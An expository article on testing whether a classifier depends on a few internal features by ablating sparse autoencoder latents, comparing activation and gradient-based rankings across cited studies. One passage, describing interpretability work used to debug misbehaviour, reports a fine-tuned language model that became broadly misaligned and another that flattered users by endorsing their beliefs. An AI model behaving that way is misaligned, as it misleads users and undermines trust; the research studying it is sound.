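# Testing whether a classifier relies on a few features by ablating top-ranked sparse autoencoder latents

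## The question and the parts of the test

Ablating top-ranked sparse autoencoder latents tests whether a classifier's prediction depends on a few internal features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few learned directions. The experimenter ranks those directions by how much they seem to matter to a prediction, removes the highest-ranked ones, and measures how much the prediction weakens. The method comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain neural networks through their internal parts. Researchers have used versions of it on image classifiers and language models.

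Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a classifier to sort photographs of aircraft into 70 families, and it labels 92.2% of the test photographs correctly. When it correctly labels a photograph of a Boeing 747, it might be relying on one or two cues, such as the hump behind the cockpit, in which case it might well mislabel a photograph where the hump is out of view. Or it might be relying on dozens of cues from the wings, engines, windows and landing gear, with no single one mattering much. The output for the photograph could be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires an experiment on the network's internals.

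### From image to prediction

A classifier processes an image in layers, each of which turns one set of numbers into another. The numbers that an intermediate layer produces are a hidden activation, written $x$ below. In Sharma's network the last set of features covers the image with a 7 × 7 grid, and each of the 49 grid positions has its own activation of 768 numbers. The network averages these over the grid, and a final layer turns the average into one score per class. The scores are the logits. A function called softmax then converts the logits $f_c$ into probabilities that add up to one:

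$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_k e^{f_k}}$$

The test tracks the logit margin, which is the target class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. The target class is whichever class the experimenter chooses to track, usually the true label or the model's original prediction. The test uses the margin because only the differences between logits affect the decision. For example, if three classes have logits of 9, 6 and 1, the first class has a margin of 3, and the probabilities are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.0003. Adding 5 to every logit gives 14, 11 and 6 but leaves the margin and the probabilities unchanged. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) accounts for this when comparing logits before and after an ablation.

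### Why neurons are a poor unit

Individual neurons, here the 768 numbers in $x$, are poor candidates for the "few internal features" because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether some subtle common property explained this, the researchers generated images that excite the neuron, and found that whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts were separate triggers. Such neurons are called polysemantic. Setting this one to zero would remove evidence about both cats and cars, so if the prediction changed, nobody could tell which loss was responsible.

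The opposite problem is at least as bad for a test that counts neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. A decision that depended on one such direction could then appear to depend on hundreds of neurons.

An SAE is an attempt to recover the directions. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

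$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The code $z$ is usually much longer than $x$ (8,192 numbers against 768 in Sharma's case), but most of its entries are zero on any given input. Each entry is a latent, and its value $z_j$ is the latent's activation. The matching column of $W_{dec}$ is the latent's decoder direction $d_j$, so the reconstruction is the sum $\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_j z_j d_j$. Ablation is simple because setting $z_j$ to zero removes only $z_j d_j$ from this sum. "Feature" is best kept for the pattern that a latent supposedly stands for (landing gear, for instance), since that interpretation can be wrong.

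Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make a two-part loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The reconstruction loss penalises differences between the original activation and the rebuilt one, while the sparsity loss penalises large or numerous latent activations. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a larger $\lambda$ drives more of the code to zero but loses information, while a smaller one gives better reconstructions from a denser code that is harder to interpret. Sharma's SAE reproduces 99.8% of the variance in the test activations. However, this loss does not use class labels or logits, so training does not push the latents to match what the classifier's later layers depend on.

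SAEs come in several variants, which differ mostly in how they enforce sparsity:

- A ReLU SAE uses the encoder and the sparsity penalty just described.
- A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest activations on each input and needs no penalty, an idea that goes back to Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*.
- A BatchTopK SAE, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced, keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ inputs during training and applies a fixed threshold afterwards.

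The choice of SAE affects what "a few" means. A TopK SAE uses the same number of latents on every input, but Bussmann and colleagues found that a BatchTopK SAE trained on a language model used a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. Removing ten latents could therefore remove all the active latents on one input and only a small fraction of them on another.

Some evidence suggests that latents represent single concepts better than neurons do. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores each unit by how similar the images that activate it are to one another. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the best neuron in every layer examined scores 0.01, while the best latents of BatchTopK SAEs score between 0.57 and 1.00. Human judges, asked which of two sets of images was more focused on one concept, agreed with the score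 79% of the time. But the SAE scores above are for the best latents, which may not be typical. Sharma picked eight latents because they looked interpretable, and still found none that responded to only one aircraft part. The landing-gear latents also responded to engines and the lower fuselage. Latents are more promising units for the test than neurons, but they aren't guaranteed to isolate one concept.

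### Active, predictive, used

It is easy to confuse the claims that a latent is active on examples of a class, that its activation predicts the class, and that the classifier uses the latent.

Activity is the easiest to observe. Bussmann and colleagues count a latent as active on an input if its activation is above zero. Sharma collected the 50 image patches that most strongly activate each latent. All 50 came from Boeing 747s for latent 3892, and all 50 came from Boeing 737s for latent 2545. Both latents look highly selective, but these patches cover only the strongest activations, and either latent could still be weakly active on many other aircraft.

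A latent predicts a class if knowing its activation, and nothing else, improves a guess about the class. How often a latent is active is a poor guide to whether it is predictive. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies a statistical selection method to latents from a small language model to find those that predict the sentiment of the input. Two of the latents it identifies as strongly predictive are active on 74% and 5.2% of inputs. A latent can also be active on every photograph of a 747 and still predict nothing, if it is equally active on every other photograph.

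A classifier uses a latent if changing the latent's activation, with everything else held fixed, changes the output. Prediction doesn't establish this, because a network can carry information that its later layers don't use. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this difference between prediction and use in a language model that answers True or False to factual statements. They ranked the SAE latents by how closely each aligned with a probe (a simple linear readout that other researchers had trained to detect truth in the model's activations), and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to that latent. Ablating latents that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Ablating an equally large set that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random latents flipped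 1%.

I would not read the whole of that gap as information the model holds and ignores.

The probe ranking did not account for how active each latent was, and ablating a barely active latent removes almost nothing. When Tiwari and colleagues chose latents by both probe alignment and activation, the share of flipped answers rose to 17.6%. Even so, a high probe ranking was weak evidence that the model used a latent.

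Sharma's aircraft latents are a similar example for images. Setting latent 3892 to zero at all 49 grid positions lowered the margin by 0.352 on average, and doing the same to latent 2545 lowered it by 0.114. Neither ablation changed any predicted labels. The classifier uses both latents a little, but far less than one might expect from their perfect selectivity.

An experimenter can find that a prediction depends on three latents without knowing what any of them represents. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, show that the patch where a latent is active often only co-occurs with what triggers it, because vision transformers mix information across the whole image. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, add that a changed prediction does not identify the visual property the latent represents.

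### The procedure

*Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) describes a general method for intervening on a vision model through an SAE. In one example, a latent for blue plumage in a bird classifier is suppressed to see whether the predicted species changes. The test for reliance on a few features adds two steps to this method, ranking the latents before the intervention and measuring the margin after it.

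1. Run the image through the classifier, record the hidden activation $x$ at the chosen layer, and fix the target class.
2. Encode $x$ with the SAE and list the active latents. Decode the unaltered code, run the rest of the network on the result, and record the margin. This is the reconstruction baseline, which accounts for the SAE's failure to rebuild $x$ perfectly.
3. Rank the active latents by their estimated importance to the target class.
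4. Set the activations of the top $k$ latents to zero, leave the others as they were, and decode to get an altered activation.
5. Run the remaining layers on the altered activation and record the new margin.
6. Subtract the new margin from the baseline margin to get the margin drop. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for larger values of $k$, and plot the drop against $k$ to get the ablation curve.

### Reliance, concentration, and the scope of a claim

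A prediction relies on a feature if removing that feature, with everything else unchanged, would change the prediction or reduce its margin. Concentration is the degree to which a few latents account for most of the margin. For example, two classifiers might both predict "Boeing 747" by a margin of 10. In the first, removing three latents lowers the margin by 8. In the second, removing 40 latents lowers it by a quarter of a point each. Both predictions rely on their latents, but only the first is concentrated. The first classifier would still predict "Boeing 747" by a margin of 2 without the three latents, so a prediction can be concentrated even if removing its top latents doesn't change the predicted class.

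How few features a classifier appears to rely on can depend on the SAE as well as on the network. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs with different training objectives by fitting a linear probe to each one's latents and then ablating the latents with the largest probe weights. With a standard SAE, removing the top 50 latents lowered the probe's accuracy at recognising actions from 19.1% to 16.3%. With an SAE trained to keep the same latents active across consecutive frames, removing only the top 10 lowered it from 20.2% to 10.9%. This is not quite the same as ablating latents inside one fixed classifier, because each SAE has its own probe, which takes the latents as direct input. The result is still a good reason to specify the SAE in any claim that a classifier relies on "a few features".

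The procedure above gives a result for one image, which is not enough to support a claim about a class. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, measure a latent's activity separately for images and classes. They count the patches of an image on which the latent exceeds a small threshold, then add up those counts over all images of a class. Two of their images, both of hens, share a latent for hens, but each also has prominent latents that the other lacks, for things like the colour yellow or a net. If ablating the net latent weakened the prediction for one of these images, that would not show that the classifier relies on the latent for hens in general.

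Reliance also varies between images. *SALVE* (2025) measures a class's reliance on a latent by how strongly one must suppress the latent's direction to cancel its contribution to the class's logit, and the required strength depends on the image's activations. Even if the result is consistent across many images, each photograph of a 747 might depend on a few latents of its own, or all of them might depend on the same few. Averaging the margin drops over the class, with a fresh ranking for every image, cannot distinguish these cases. The experimenter has to check whether the same latents rank highly across images, or fix one list for the whole class and ablate it on photographs not used to choose it.

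## Ranking the latents behind a prediction

An ablation curve depends on the order in which the experimenter removes the latents. If 64 latents are active on a photograph, there are about 150 billion ways to choose ten of them, too many to test, so the experimenter ranks the latents and removes them in that order. If the ranking puts irrelevant latents at the top, the margin will barely move over the first ten removals, and the prediction will seem to rest on many small cues even if it rests on three latents further down the list.

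Some rankings use only how active each latent is. Others estimate how much each latent adds to the target class's margin. These require more information about the classifier, but removing their top-ranked latents usually damages the prediction more.

### Rankings by activation

The simplest ranking sorts the latents by their activation $z_j$ on the image in question. This is enough if the SAE reads one vector per image. Often it reads many. Sharma's aircraft network has 49 grid positions, and the CLIP model that Lim and colleagues studied has 196 image patches plus a class token, an extra position that gathers information about the whole image. Each latent then has a separate activation $z_{j,p}$ at each position $p$, and the experimenter has to turn these into one score. The usual choices are the mean over the $P$ positions and the maximum:

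$$\bar{z}_j = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} z_{j,p}, \qquad z_j^{\max} = \max_p z_{j,p}$$

The mean favours latents that are active over a large area, such as one for sky or runway. The maximum favours latents that are very active somewhere, which suits small details but lets a single odd patch put a latent at the top. Suppose a latent for the hump of a 747 has an activation of 12 at two of the 49 positions and zero elsewhere, while a latent for sky has an activation of 1 at 40 positions and zero elsewhere. The sky latent has the higher mean (0.82 against 0.49), but the hump latent has the higher maximum (12 against 1). The same choice arises for text, where the positions are tokens (words or pieces of words).

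To get one list for a whole class, the experimenter can average the image scores over the set $I_c$ of images in class $c$. This class mean favours latents that are active on typical members of the class, though a few images with extreme activations can also raise it. The alternative is Lim and colleagues' count of the patches on which a latent exceeds a small threshold $\tau$, added up over the class:

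$$n_{j,c} = \sum_{i \in I_c} \sum_{p} \mathbb{1}\!\left[z_{j,p}^{(i)} > \tau\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. An activation just above the threshold adds as much to the count as one a hundred times larger, so extreme values can't dominate the list, but a latent can rank highly by being weakly active often and over large areas. Lim and colleagues note that a very frequent latent may represent a common concept or may be noise.

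Neither the class mean nor the class count depends on other classes, so a latent for sky could top the list for every aircraft in the dataset. Lim and colleagues therefore also rank latents by their count over the whole dataset for comparison. Removing the latents on that list affected accuracy much less than removing those on the class lists.

### The scale of a latent is arbitrary

Ranking by $z_j$ alone has a technical flaw. Latent $j$ adds the vector $z_j d_j$ to the reconstruction, and doubling the activation while halving the decoder direction leaves this vector the same:

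$$(2z_j)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}d_j\right) = z_j d_j$$

In a ReLU SAE, one can make this change by doubling the latent's encoder weights and bias and halving its decoder column. Every reconstruction and the effect of ablating any latent stay exactly the same, but the ranking can change. If two latents have activations of 5 and 4 and decoder directions of length one, the first ranks higher. Making the change to the second latent raises its activation to 8, so it then ranks above the first. The count has the same problem whenever $\tau$ is above zero, because rescaling can push an activation across the threshold.

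Multiplying the activation by the length of the decoder direction fixes this. The score $z_j \lVert d_j \rVert$ is 5 for the first latent and 4 for the second, both before and after the change. It is also the length of the vector that ablation removes. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) calls this score the latent's energy and gives every decoder direction a length of one, so the energy equals the activation. Many SAEs have this constraint, but an experimenter using someone else's SAE should check, and $z_j \lVert d_j \rVert$ is the safer score either way.

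### From activation to contribution

The length of the removed vector says nothing about whether the classifier's later layers respond to it. When the SAE sits just before a linear readout, it is possible to work out the response exactly. A linear readout gives each class a weight vector $w_c$ and a constant $\beta_c$, and computes the logit as $f_c = w_c \cdot \hat{x} + \beta_c$. The margin between the target class and its strongest rival is then

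$$m = (w_{\text{target}} - w_{\text{rival}}) \cdot \hat{x} + (\beta_{\text{target}} - \beta_{\text{rival}})$$

Replacing $\hat{x}$ with the sum $b_{dec} + \sum_j z_j d_j$ gives

$$m = \text{constant} + \sum_j z_j\,(w_{\text{target}} - w_{\text{rival}}) \cdot d_j$$

Each latent has its own term in this sum, and setting $z_j$ to zero deletes that term and nothing else. So the contribution of latent $j$ to the margin is

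$$c_j = z_j\,(w_{\text{target}} - w_{\text{rival}}) \cdot d_j$$

Ablating latent $j$ lowers the margin by exactly $c_j$, provided the same class remains the strongest rival. Contributions are additive, so removing the $k$ latents with the largest $c_j$ lowers the margin against that rival more than removing any other $k$. Doubling $z_j$ and halving $d_j$ leaves $c_j$ unchanged. If the network averages its grid positions and passes the result straight to the readout, $z_j$ becomes the mean over positions, which is a reason to prefer the mean to the maximum for that network.

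The formula also shows how a strongly active latent can contribute nothing. Writing the dot product in terms of the angle $\theta_j$ between the two vectors gives

$$c_j = z_j \lVert d_j \rVert \; \lVert w_{\text{target}} - w_{\text{rival}} \rVert \cos\theta_j$$

An activation ranking captures the first part, $z_j \lVert d_j \rVert$. The length of the weight difference is the same for every latent, but the ranking also leaves out the cosine, which can be zero or negative. The cosine is zero when the latent affects both classes' logits equally or affects neither. For example, a latent for "large airliner" might add 4 to the logits for both the 747 and the 777. It would be very active and might be essential for ruling out biplanes, but it would add nothing to the margin between the two airliners. A negative cosine means that the latent shifts the margin toward the rival, so ablating it raises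 the margin. The test should therefore rank latents by their signed contribution, since sorting by absolute size would mix evidence for the target with evidence against it.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from the language model Gemma 2 9B. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating one latent removes vectors with a combined length of 97 and raises the probability only to 0.353. Ablating another removes a quarter as much and raises it to 0.403. The example shows that a larger removal can have a smaller effect, but Guo and colleagues picked it afterwards as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

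### The gradient form

Most SAEs sit earlier in the network, with several layers between the reconstruction and the logits. There is then no single weight vector for each class. The gradient of the margin takes its place. This is the list of slopes that says how fast the margin would change if each number in $\hat{x}$ changed slightly. Multiplying the slope for a latent by its activation gives an estimate of what ablation would do:

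$$m(z) - m(z \text{ with } z_j = 0) \;\approx\; z_j \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_j} \;=\; z_j\, d_j \cdot \nabla_{\hat{x}}\, m$$

With several positions, the experimenter computes this product at each one and sums the results. For a linear readout, the gradient is $w_{\text{target}} - w_{\text{rival}}$, so the estimate reduces to $c_j$. Researchers call the general version attribution patching, or activation times gradient.

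The approximation estimates every latent's effect with one backward pass through the network, whereas measuring the true effects takes a separate forward pass for each latent. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, typically use an SAE with two million latents and consider separate passes for all of them too computationally demanding. But for a single image with 64 active latents, running 64 passes through an image classifier is practical. An experimenter with enough compute for those passes can rank the latents by their measured effects and skip the approximation.

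The estimate assumes that the slope stays about the same as the activation falls to zero. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that it does badly on a plateau, where the slope is close to zero even though a large enough change would matter. When a classifier is 99.99% confident, its probability is on such a plateau, so nearly every latent would appear to contribute nothing. This is one reason to take the gradient of the margin instead of the probability. Plateaus inside the network can still make the estimate inaccurate. Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the slope over several steps between zero and the actual activation, but it requires one backward pass per step.

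Dupre la Tour and Mossing explain that ranking by the gradient alone finds latents that could strongly affect the output if they became more active, even if they are inactive on the given input. Multiplying the gradient by the activation restricts the ranking to latents that did affect the output. Only these are relevant to ablation, since setting an inactive latent to zero changes nothing.

### What the choice of ranking does to the result

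*Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the choice of ranking matters in a language model by comparing its method, GradSAE, with a ranking by mean activation over the prompt's tokens. GradSAE multiplies each latent's activation by the gradient of the model's score for its own answer, averages the product over the same tokens, and keeps only the latents with a positive average.

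Shu and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B and an SAE with about 131,000 latents at layer 9. Their questions came from SQuAD, a reading test in which each answer is a short phrase from a passage of about 120 words. They kept only the ones the model answered correctly, so its exact-match score (the share of answers that match a reference answer word for word, ignoring punctuation and articles) started at 100%. They then set the top latents for each question to zero at every token and had the model answer again.

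| Latents removed | Exact match, ranked by activation | Exact match, ranked by gradient × activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.79% | 80.45% |
| 10 | 91.81% | 51.21% |
| 20 | 85.47% | 39.48% |
| 30 | 75.42% | 37.80% |
| About 51 | 53.42% | 30.58% |

Removing the single top latent by gradient times activation did more damage than removing the top 20 by activation. Removing the top ten by gradient times activation spoiled almost half of the answers. Someone who removed only the top ten by activation would have wrongly concluded that the answers depend very little on any small set of latents.

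The gap between the two rankings was larger deeper in the network. At layer 31, removing the largest of these sets left 69.52% of answers intact with the activation ranking and 6.53% with GradSAE. The gap was smaller in a second model, Llama 3 8B, where removing ten latents left 80.02% intact with the activation ranking and 58.14% with GradSAE.

SQuAD has several questions for each passage, so Shu and colleagues also measured how much of the list of top latents stayed the same between questions about the same passage. The overlap was 89.91% with the activation ranking and 50.46% with GradSAE. This suggests that the activation ranking did so badly because it mostly reflected the passage, which takes up most of the prompt, and changed little when the answer changed. An activation ranking for an image classifier could easily reflect the background in the same way.

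The two methods also chose quite different latents. Only 18.06% of the latents on the activation list were also on the GradSAE list. This figure is for the lists of about 51 latents, and the overlap between the top tens may differ. The overlap is hard to judge without knowing how many latents the methods chose from, because two random sets of 51 would share about half their members if drawn from 100 latents but almost none if drawn from thousands.

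The experiment has some limits as a guide to classifiers. Exact match counts an answer with one extra word as a failure. At layer 20, removing the largest GradSAE set left 9.06% of answers exactly right, but a score that gives partial credit was still 38.35%. GradSAE also uses the answer's own score, not its lead over an alternative, so some of its top latents may help the model produce any fluent answer. As a check, Shu and colleagues removed latents from the bottom of each ranking, which preserved at least 98% of answers at layer 9. But they did not match the top and bottom sets by how much of the activation each set removed.

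Dreyer and colleagues ran a similar comparison on images. They trained an SAE with 30,000 latents, 64 of them active at a time, on the class token after the last layer of CLIP. They took 50 images from each of 100 ImageNet classes and tracked the similarity between each image and the name of its class. In the deletion test, they set the ten top-ranked latents to zero one after another. In the insertion test, they started with every latent at zero and restored them in rank order.

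They summarised each deletion test by the area under the curve, where a lower score means a faster fall in similarity. Activation times gradient scored about 17, energy between 19 and 22, and a random order of the active latents about 25. Ranking by energy, which doesn't use the gradient, was therefore clearly better than chance here, but it achieved only around half the improvement of activation times gradient. Activation times gradient also restored the similarity fastest in the insertion test. Integrated gradients with ten steps did about as well overall, and generally better when more latents were removed, but took about ten times as much compute.

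The energy ranking gave odd results at the first step in two of the larger CLIP models. Dreyer and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the most active latents add nothing to the output, or even counteract it.

Their comparison also included a version of the linear formula. The logit lens is a technique that passes a decoder direction through the readout on its own to see which outputs it supports. Multiplying the result by the activation gives something close to $z_j\,w \cdot d_j$. This did about as well as the gradient in the deletion test but often worse in the insertion test, even though only a normalisation step and a linear projection separate the SAE from CLIP's output. The reason is that CLIP uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the image's vector. Dreyer and colleagues show that, up to a positive factor and ignoring a small bias term, activation times gradient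 equals

$$\cos(v_j, t) - y\,\cos(v_j, x)$$

Here $v_j$ is the decoder direction after normalisation and projection, $t$ is the text vector, $x$ is the final image vector, and $y$ is the current similarity between image and text. The logit lens gives only the first term. The second term reduces the score of a latent that points the same way as the whole image vector, since removing it would mostly shorten that vector, which doesn't affect the similarity. Ranking the latents can therefore require the gradient even when the readout looks linear.

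A list of latents for a whole class should be based on images from that class. Dreyer and colleagues got a list that worked well by averaging the scores over such images. When they averaged over 500 random images instead, every ranking that depended on the images did much worse, and the plain logit lens, which uses no images, did best.

These tests tracked similarity to a single class name. A latent that raises the similarity to every class name would rank highly in them but add nothing to a margin. The ablation test should therefore rank latents using the gradient of the margin.

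### Scores based on correlation

A third approach ranks latents by how closely their activations follow the output across many inputs. The experimenter might use a correlation, the difference in mean activation between two groups of inputs, or the coefficient of a linear probe. Unlike plain activation, these scores depend on the output, but they are based only on observing the model run. Guo and colleagues prove that such observations cannot, in general, determine what an intervention would do.

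Their simplest case has two prompts with activations $x_1$ and $x_2$. Let $F(x)$ be the model's output, and choose a direction $v$ of length one at right angles to $x_1 - x_2$. Now consider a second model with the output

$$F_t(x) = F(x) + t\, v \cdot (x - x_1)$$

The extra term is zero at $x_1$, and at $x_2$ because $v$ is perpendicular to the difference between them. The two models therefore give the same outputs on both prompts, and any correlation, probe or test computed from those prompts is also the same. But moving the activation a distance $\varepsilon$ along $v$ changes the second model's output by $\varepsilon t$ more than the first's. Since $t$ can be any number, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size, positive or negative.

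The general result covers any intervention whose average change to the activation lies partly outside the directions in which the observed activations differ. Ablation easily meets this condition when inputs are few and activations have thousands of dimensions. Guo and colleagues worked with groups of at most eleven prompts, whose activations vary in at most ten directions. Under this condition, a correlation can't be treated as a measured effect. With enough varied inputs, the observed differences can fill the whole space, and the argument no longer applies. It also doesn't apply to someone who has the network's weights, since they can compute the gradient.

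Ranking latents by their correlation with the output can mislead even with unlimited data. Suppose two latents always have the same activation, and the readout uses only the second. The first correlates perfectly with the output, but ablating it doesn't change the output. For example, propellers and straight wings mostly occur together, and an image classifier might have a latent for each but use only one.

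Guo and colleagues ablated latents one at a time in four language models (GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.1 8B) on tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. They compared the change in the log-probability of the answer with two predictions, one from activation times gradient and the other from a linear probe that relates the output to the latent's direction at the last token of the prompt. Among ablations that had any effect, activation times gradient predicted the correct sign of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe.

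Random guessing would get the sign right 50% of the time, so the probe's result needs some explanation. The probe reads only the last token. If a latent is active earlier in the prompt but not at the last token, the probe predicts no change, and Guo and colleagues count that as a wrong sign. Much of the shortfall comes from these cases, so the figures don't show that correlations tend to have the wrong sign. Probes that averaged over all positions avoided most of these cases, but they still disagreed in sign with the gradient estimate for between 16% and 54% of latents, which is weak support for using them.

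A ranking depends on the size of each effect as well as its sign, and the gradient predicted size less consistently than sign. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.94 for GPT-2 and 0.97 for Llama, but only 0.60 and 0.57 for the two Gemma models. The effect of removing a set of latents can be even harder to predict. On one prompt about Italy, the summed estimates for ten latents implied that removing them would raise the probability of the correct answer, but removing them lowered it. The gradient is therefore useful for choosing which latents to ablate, but their effect still has to be measured by ablating them.

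Guo and colleagues also compared the ranking methods directly. For each task, they used part of the data to choose up to ten latents by each method, then ablated those latents on held-out prompts. The gradient-based sets had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation, by a rank test or by probe coefficient in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had larger average effects than sets chosen by the difference in mean activation between high-scoring and low-scoring prompts in 24 of the 28. The same was true in 23 of the 28 against a more elaborate statistical method called FDFI, but that comparison was too uncertain to show which method was better. Guo and colleagues designed this test after seeing their main results, and it did not include a plain activation ranking. The most similar method they tested was the difference in means, whose results were closer to the gradient's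 than those of the other simple scores.

### Subtracting what two outputs share

Ranking by the margin removes latents that support the target and its rival equally. Dupre la Tour and Mossing, who work at OpenAI, apply the same idea to language models, where there is no fixed list of classes. They studied a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly as a result. For each prompt, they sampled one misaligned answer and one acceptable answer, and computed every latent's attribution to each. The attribution of latent $i$ at token $t$ is

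$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation at that token, $\bar{a}$ is its average over many prompts, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss. The loss is higher when the answer is less probable. The formula estimates how much the loss would rise if the activation along $d_i$ were set to its average, so it corresponds to mean ablation. It uses the full activation along the decoder direction instead of the encoder's $z_i$. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged the difference in attribution between the two answers over 35 pairs and kept the 100 latents with the largest average differences. If a latent makes both answers more probable, perhaps because it helps with grammar, its attributions largely cancel out.

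For comparison, they took the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. They then steered the model by adding or subtracting each latent's direction while it wrote new answers. More of the latents chosen by attribution than by activation difference changed how often the model gave misaligned answers, and their average effect was larger. The same was true in another experiment, with 148 pairs, on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have.

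This supports ranking latents by attribution rather than activation, but less directly than the ablation results do. Steering can push a latent far beyond its normal range, so a latent that steers well isn't necessarily one that the original answer depended on. The two lists also came from different comparisons as well as different formulas, with one comparison between two answers by the same model and the other between two models.

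### What activation ranking still offers

Activation ranking does worse in these comparisons, but it requires only the SAE and stored activations, so an experimenter can compute it without running the rest of the network. It needs no gradients, which helps when the software or hardware supports only forward passes. It also doesn't depend on the target class or the readout, so the same list works for every class and stays valid if someone trains a new final layer on the same activations.

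Ranking by activation may also select latents that are easier to interpret. Dreyer and colleagues measured how visually similar each latent's most activating images are to one another, and found a correlation of 0.75 between this similarity and the strength of the activation. They use activation as a stand-in for relevance when they search CLIP for unexpected concepts without a particular output in mind.

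Activation ranking also has the subtler advantage of not using the margin, which makes a large drop in the margin more surprising. A gradient ranking selects latents whose removal appears to lower the margin on a given image, so a large drop on that same image is partly a result of the selection. With activation ranking, a small drop is much less informative than a large one, because the latents that the classifier relies on may be further down the list.

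## Removing latents before the activation is rebuilt

After ranking the latents, the experimenter removes some of them by subtracting vectors, then reruns the rest of the network. The resulting margin drop depends on what the experimenter subtracts from, what value replaces each activation, how many positions the change covers, and whether the ranking stays fixed as latents are removed.

### Masking and scaling

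The SAE sits between the classifier's early layers, which produce the activation $x$, and its late layers, which turn $x$ into logits. The experimenter encodes $x$, sets $z_j$ to zero for every latent $j$ in a set $S$, and decodes the result. A hook (a short function that intercepts a layer's output) usually replaces $x$ with the decoded activation before the late layers run.

With a TopK SAE, the mask has to come after the largest activations are selected. If it comes before, the next largest latents replace the masked ones, so removing ten latents can also add ten others. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, mask first deliberately, to test how well a language model runs on a restricted pool of latents. Masking first would be a mistake in an ablation test, because the margin would reflect the added latents as well as the removed ones.

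Many SAEs read a shifted and rescaled activation, $(x - \mu)/\alpha$, so a latent's contribution in the network's own units is $\alpha z_j d_j$. Leaving out $\alpha$ is another easy mistake, and it makes every ablation too strong or too weak by that factor. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, accounts for this scaling explicitly for two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and also tests the code on altered copies of each SAE. In one copy, Li reorders and rescales the latents without changing their contributions, so every ablation should have the same effect as in the original. The formulas below leave $\alpha$ out.

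### Two starting points

Write $v$ for the sum of the contributions that the experimenter wants to remove, and $e$ for the reconstruction error:

$$v = \sum_{j \in S} z_j d_j, \qquad e = x - \hat{x}$$

Decoding the masked code gives the masked-reconstruction form, in which the late layers receive $\hat{x} - v$. The error-preserving form subtracts $v$ from the original activation instead, so the late layers receive $x - v$.

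| | Masked reconstruction | Error-preserving |
|---|---|---|
| Activation before ablation | $\hat{x}$ | $x$ |
| Activation after ablation | $\hat{x} - v$ | $x - v$ |
| Activation with every latent removed | $b_{dec}$ | $b_{dec} + e$ |
| Margin drop | $m(\hat{x}) - m(\hat{x} - v)$ | $m(x) - m(x - v)$ |

Sharma uses the masked form, as do Lim and colleagues. Tiwari and colleagues use the error-preserving form, as does Li. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) also uses the error-preserving form, subtracting latents from GPT-2's activations at every token.

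Both forms subtract the same vector, and their starting points differ by $e$. If the late layers are an affine readout (a weighted sum plus a constant) and the strongest rival stays the same, the margin is $m(a) = u \cdot a + \beta$ for some fixed vector $u$. Then

$$m(\hat{x}) - m(\hat{x} - v) = u \cdot v = m(x) - m(x - v)$$

and the two drops are identical, however bad the reconstruction is.

The error-preserving and masked forms can give different drops in the margin if the rival changes, even with an affine readout. Suppose an ablation lowers the logit for the Boeing 747 by 2, raises the logit for the 767 by 1.5 and leaves the logit for the 777 unchanged. The error-preserving form starts from the original activation. If the logits for the 747, 777 and 767 start at 9, 6 and 4, they end at 7, 6 and 5.5, and the margin falls by 2, from 3 to 1. The masked form starts from the reconstruction.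 If the reconstruction gives the 767 a logit of 5 instead of 4 and leaves the other two unchanged, the logits end at 7, 6 and 6.5. The 767 is then the rival instead of the 777, and the margin falls by 2.5, from 3 to 0.5.

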